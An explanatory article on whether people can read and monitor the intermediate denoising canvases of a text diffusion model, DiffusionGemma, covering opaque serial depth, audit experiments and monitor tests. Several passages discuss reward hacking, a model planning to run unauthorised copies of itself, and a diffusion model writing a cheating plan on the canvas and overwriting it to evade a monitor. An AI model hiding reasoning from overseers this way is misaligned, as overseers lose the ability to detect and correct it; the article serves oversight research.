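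These figures are for a single user. In Google DeepMind's tests, DiffusionGemma kept its advantage up to about 32 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, Gemma 4 produced more text in total, because the chip no longer had idle capacity for diffusion to use.

For a long sequential calculation, diffusion's advantage depends on how much text the model writes for each dependent step. Suppose either model can do one step per pass, and each result takes five tokens to write. Gemma 4 without drafting needs five passes per result, or about 25 milliseconds, and DiffusionGemma needs one, or about 14. Diffusion is still faster, but by less than a factor of two. If each result fits in a single token, Gemma 4 needs 4.9 milliseconds, while DiffusionGemma still needs about 14, nearly three times as long.

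## Whether the restored sequence can be read

A diffusion model working through a long calculation produces a series of partly finished canvases. People who oversee AI systems would like to use these canvases to learn how the model reached its answer, as they now do with an autoregressive model's chain of thought. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, an audit that Google DeepMind published in June 2026, some misbehaviour often shows up only in the chain of thought. One example is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without really doing the task.

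The case for expecting the same openness from diffusion models has four premises:

1. Hard tasks need more serial depth than one pass of the network provides.
2. The extra depth has to pass through the canvas.
3. People can read the canvas.
4. What they read there explains the answer.

If all four are true, someone who reads the canvases can follow how the model solved any hard task. Tomek Korbak and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 about autoregressive models, with the chain of thought in place of the canvas.

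### Do hard tasks need more than one pass?

The theory of inherently sequential problems supports this premise, if the usual conjectures hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add the example of planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. Shallow circuits of reasonable size probably cannot solve this planning problem in general. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out on their website that a wider network would not help.

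Redwood Research argues that the plans people fear most from AI systems also need long chains of reasoning. For example, a model would probably have to develop a strategy and revise it several times to start running unauthorised copies of itself inside a company. This is plausible, but worst-case theorems do not prove it for any particular plan. Redwood accepts that models can do some harmful things with little serial reasoning, and flattering a user may take only one pass.

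Models can also do more in a single pass than they used to. The audit cites recent findings that leading models increasingly combine several facts without writing out intermediate steps, and that meaningless filler tokens can improve their answers to mathematical questions. The premise therefore applies to fewer tasks as models improve.

### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through a state that people can interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2026. They treat all the passes in a model's run as one large circuit and mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and the tokens of a chain of thought. Each readable point is a function of earlier readable points, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest of these functions.

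The depth of a function here means the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. As with the complexity classes, the circuit's size must be polynomial, in this case in the number of network parameters. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so researchers count the operations on the longest path of a circuit they already have, which gives an upper bound on the function's depth.

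Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Layer | Multiplying by weights | Adding up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

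All the multiplications in a layer happen at the same time, so they count once, and adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds.

If people can read only the input and the output, the opaque serial depth is 9. If they could also read the four values that leave the first hidden layer, the depth would fall to 7 without any change to the network's computation, because the longest unreadable stretch would then run from those values to the output.

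An autoregressive transformer writes a readable token after each pass, so its opaque serial depth is that of one pass, however long the chain of thought. Some experimental models feed their final vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If nobody can read those vectors, 1,000 rounds have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

If people can read the intermediate tokens, text diffusion is like ordinary chain of thought in that no unreadable stretch of computation is longer than one pass. Each token on the canvas comes from one pass over the tokens of the previous step, so this holds however many steps the model takes. The total serial depth still grows with the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want this combination of high serial depth and low opaque serial depth.

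In plain masked diffusion, the extra depth must pass through the canvas because nothing else carries over from one step to the next. However, the measure shows only how much reasoning is possible. If the theorem by Liu and colleagues applies, the canvases show only an answer becoming sharper, and most of the computation happens inside a single pass.

The measure can also count operations that have nothing to do with reasoning. Redwood found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, repeatedly normalises groups of 16 numbers. This adds about 12,200 to its depth under Redwood's version of the measure, although the procedure uses no learned weights and cannot support a hidden plan.

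### Two scores for DiffusionGemma

Because DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors can carry a calculation that never appears in the text, the audit calculated its opaque serial depth under two assumptions.

| Model | What people can read | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Every token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Finished text and the states between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
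| DiffusionGemma | Finished text only | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

All three figures are for a context of 256,000 tokens, and the last one assumes the maximum of 48 denoising steps. At the usual 12 to 16 steps, DiffusionGemma's opaque depth would be about seven to ten times that of Gemma 4. These ratios are rough because they compare upper bounds. The automatic calculator also inflates the figures by counting a sorting operation that the models use only for efficiency.

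The score depends almost entirely on whether people can read the states between steps. The tokens are easy to read, but each vector has thousands of coordinates and could in principle carry much more information than the token beside it.

### Can people read the states between steps?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect the intermediate canvases to be readable. During training, developers usually compare the result of a single denoising step with the original text. This pushes the output of every step towards human text and does not reward the model for storing hidden information there. If developers ran several steps before making the comparison, training would also favour intermediate states that help later steps, whether or not people could understand them.

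DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors are at least built from token embeddings, which are readable. To find out how much else the vectors carry, the audit's researchers removed most of the information from them and checked whether the model still worked.

Suppose the network gives "happy" a probability of 60 percent and "glad" 25 percent at some position, and spreads the other 15 percent unevenly over thousands of words. In one version of the test, the researchers left every probability above 3 percent unchanged and spread the remainder evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. This kept "happy" and "glad" but erased anything the small probabilities might have encoded. In another version, they kept the eight most likely tokens.

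Under either restriction, DiffusionGemma did as well as the unmodified model on benchmarks of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Keeping fewer tokens tended to lower its scores. The researchers note that the model never saw such evenly spread probabilities in training, so the test may overstate how much the erased information matters.

A few tokens per position might still be hard to understand, for example if the model used them as a code. The researchers compared these tokens with the model's final text. They ran DiffusionGemma on 800 real user prompts, with up to four canvases per answer and 48 steps per canvas. They counted a token as explained if the same token, or one of the 50 tokens most similar to it, appeared in the final text within ten positions of the original position.

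More than 85 percent of the tokens with a probability above 3 percent passed this test, even in the first denoising steps. Many of the eight most likely tokens failed it, particularly in later steps, when the network often gives almost all the probability to one token and the other seven are close to noise. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out hidden reasoning in these unlikely tokens.

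This is good evidence that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the final text. A rare word is unlikely to pass the test by accident, because the rules accept at most 1,071 tokens out of a vocabulary of about 262,000, but commas and common words pass much more easily. A bigger limitation is that the test counts tokens as readable when they resemble the final text, while an overseer may care most about tokens that don't resemble it.

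In August 2026, follow-up experiments restricted each vector further, to its single most likely token. With the normal sampler, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. A sampler that accepted tokens more cautiously and allowed 96 steps instead of 48 largely prevented this, and the model then performed well. The initial poor results therefore seem to come mainly from the normal sampler. However, doubling the step limit also gives the model more serial depth, which may have made up for some of the lost information.

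In the same experiments, less likely tokens did sometimes affect the result. When asked to choose a letter and then write the one three places later in the alphabet, DiffusionGemma usually answered G and J. The experimenters raised the probability of H at the first position while leaving G as the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K. When they raised the probabilities of several letters at once, the probabilities of the matching answers all rose more often than chance would predict, so the model can apply this simple shift to several possibilities in parallel. They found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute values.

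In another case, the task was to write a palindrome made of whole words. The model began with a phrase about falling leaves and later switched to "All for one and one for all", whose tokens had been gaining probability at the same positions. Removing those tokens early could prevent the switch.

To see the second phrase becoming more likely, someone would have had to log other likely tokens as well as the most likely ones, but they could then have read it without special tools. The experiments found no complex reasoning that people could not interpret, although only a small selection of tasks was tested.

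### Redwood's stricter definition

Sheffield and colleagues define readability by how developers built and trained a model, rather than by what an audit finds. They call their version of opaque serial depth NLS ("natural-language-rooted node separated") depth. A state counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material such as text or code. It must also consist of tokens whose meanings come from that training, and developers must not have modified the model to encode some other kind of data in those tokens.

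Developers must also avoid backpropagating through the state. Backpropagating here means calculating how tiny changes in the state would affect later steps, and adjusting the model's weights accordingly. Training this way could make the state more useful to the model in ways that have no meaning for people.

LLaDA and Dream meet these conditions because they pass only tokens and masks between steps. DiffusionGemma does not, because its vectors have no clear counterpart in human text. Its NLS depth therefore grows with the number of denoising steps, regardless of what the audit found. Redwood says work like the audit is worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace readable text. It also predicts that such methods will become less effective as models grow.

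Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a similar design, in which a model's chain of thought consists of probability distributions over tokens. They argue that these models should still count as interpretable as long as the training is unchanged.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of NLS depth. A developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to audit, and use it to decide which model to build. But it does not reflect most of what training later does to the text, so a model whose chain of thought became unreadable during reinforcement learning would keep its low NLS depth. The audit's tests are more informative for a model that already exists.

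Diffusion text may also be harder to follow than a chain of thought, even when the NLS depth is low. Redwood suspects that even diffusion models that pass only tokens will reason much less legibly, because the reasoning happens all over the canvas at once. It describes a stricter alternative that limits how many tokens a model may write in one pass, where a sentence would be acceptable but 10,000 tokens would be a concern. LLaDA's 32-token blocks might meet such a limit, but DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas would be harder to defend.

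Raw scores from the two measures are not comparable because Redwood's measure allows more powerful gates. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood calculates a depth of at most 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues found 4,490.

### Does a readable canvas explain the answer?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that people can understand every intermediate state without understanding the reasoning. In their example, the canvas reads "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next. The two canvases show that the model's best guess changed, but the reason for the change is in the pass between them.

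A chain of thought usually does better because it imitates the way people write out their reasoning, so it gives the steps as well as the results. Opaque serial depth does not measure this advantage, so a diffusion model can have the same score as an autoregressive model and still be harder to understand. The audit therefore distinguishes variable transparency, the ability to read the intermediate states, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to work out from those states how the model reached its output.

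One of the audit's examples closely resembles the change from 8 to 7. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. At step 3, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit number. A two-digit answer would move all the text after it one place to the right, so the canvas held two overlapping versions of the same sentence. At step 4, the model chose 9. Over the next three steps, it worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 further down the canvas, then changed the answer to 8.

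The record of steps shows that the model wrote the working before the final answer, although the working appears after the answer on the page. It does not fully explain why the model changed 9 to 8. The square roots of 400 and 800 are 20 and about 28.3, so there are nine squares if 400 itself counts and eight if it does not. The model may have corrected a miscount or switched from including 400 to excluding it, and the record would show the same change in either case.

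The researchers also saw cases where the model generated an answer early and did not correct it after the reasoning was complete, often when changing the answer would have meant moving the text that followed.

Intermediate states explain more when each step is small and follows a known rule. In a Collatz sequence, an even number is halved to get the next number, and an odd number is tripled and increased by one. The sequence from 7 begins 7, 22, 11, 34, 17. When DiffusionGemma continued such a sequence, it could not guess more than one number ahead. A reader who knows the rule and watches the numbers settle one after another has a nearly complete account of the calculation. This is a single example, but it matches what the theory predicts for a network that can do only one step of the sequence in each pass.

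On other tasks the model plans ahead. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it had nearly settled the length of its answer after one denoising step, before choosing most of the words. When writing a program to classify sequences of brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions, because the word was likely to appear but its position was not yet settled. It also tended to write a program's main logic before the variables and comments that precede it. In these cases, the order of the finished text is a poor guide to the order of the reasoning.

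In the audit's most important example, a token that the reasoning needed is missing from the final text. The researchers asked for a sequence like Fibonacci's, where each number is the sum of the two before it, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. For example, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the later numbers, and replaced it with "Gold" once those numbers had settled. (In some runs, "Gold" rose to second or third place but never replaced the digit.)

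A reader who knows the instructions can work out the missing digit in this case. A reader without them could not tell from the final text what the later numbers depended on. An autoregressive model cannot remove a token after using it, because it never changes what it has written.

Readable reasoning may also have played no part in producing the answer. In the August follow-up, DiffusionGemma often settled on the answer to an easy problem before it had finished the reasoning, and replacing parts of that reasoning with random tokens then had little effect on the answer. On harder problems, the answer tended to settle after the reasoning and depended on it more, which supports the idea that hard tasks force a model to use the canvas. In experiments by Yeom and colleagues, LLaDA also often fixed its answer before most of the reasoning, so its reasoning may not have contributed to the answer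 either.

### Reading the final text or every step

A monitor, whether a person or another AI model, can read either the model's final text or the full record of its denoising steps. The audit's monitoring tests used only the final text, including the written reasoning.

These tests came from a collection by Melody Guan and colleagues. In some of them, the experimenter adds something to the prompt, such as a hint about the answer, and the monitor has to infer from the response whether the addition influenced the model. In others, every correct solution has to use one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence of one of them. Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

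This result warrants caution because only six of the 12 tests allowed a comparison. In five of the six excluded tests, at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. In the other, which checks whether a model lies about completing a task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The excluded tests include both of those about deliberate deception, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well a monitor would catch a model that was trying to mislead it.

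DiffusionGemma's answers in these tests also spanned many canvases. Only finished text carries over from one canvas to the next, so over a long answer the model behaves much like an autoregressive one. Reasoning that fits within one canvas could be harder to monitor, but the researchers have not yet tested this. DiffusionGemma might, however, have done better if its reasoning had been as long as Gemma 4's. It wrote less, and Guan and colleagues had found that shorter chains of thought are usually harder to monitor.

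The full record of steps would have shown the digit 3 before "Gold" replaced it, the competing palindromes, and the order in which the model worked. A monitor might learn more from this record than from an ordinary chain of thought, which contains no discarded alternatives. The audit lists this as a question for future research.

Such a record would be very long. For an AIME answer that takes 391 passes, recording the most likely token at all 256 positions after every pass would produce roughly 100,000 tokens, and recording the top eight would produce about 800,000. A practical monitor would need to skip the many positions where nothing changes. Anyone can save the record for an open model such as DiffusionGemma, but only the developer can do so for a proprietary model such as Mercury.

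### How training on outcomes could change the result

The audit covers one model after one course of training. Its researchers warn that intermediate states could become much harder to interpret if developers used a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for its final result.

Such training does not check whether each denoising step brings the canvas closer to human text. If an odd arrangement of tokens or a pattern of small probabilities helps the next step reach the right answer, training strengthens it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that in current reasoning models this pressure is still much weaker than the influence of human text, but that far more reinforcement learning could change that.

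DiffusionGemma has already had some training of this kind, in the reinforcement learning stage that the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes. Its states remained mostly readable afterwards, so the audit's results are mildly encouraging. They do not show how much more of this training the model could undergo before its states became less readable.

Developers might also penalise a model during training whenever its final text reveals a plan to cheat. To avoid the penalty, an autoregressive model that needs to write the plan down must disguise it or give it up. A diffusion model could instead write the plan on the canvas, use it, and overwrite it before the last step, as DiffusionGemma did with the digit 3. The final text would then contain no plan to penalise.

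There is no evidence that DiffusionGemma reasons strategically during denoising and hides this from its final answer. Its design would also make this difficult, because each new canvas starts with only the finished text of earlier ones. The model would have to develop and use a hidden plan within one 256-token canvas, or reconstruct the plan on every canvas. Larger canvases would make hiding a plan easier. The audit's researchers propose deliberately training a version of DiffusionGemma to hide strategic reasoning in this way, so that others can test their monitors on a known case.

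Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe another check, replacing a model's intermediate text with a paraphrase to see whether its performance falls. A large fall suggests the model was using something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. The test is harder to interpret for a diffusion model, because a half-finished canvas may have no clear meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. The test would work best on the finished canvases of a long answer, where the text is already easiest to read.
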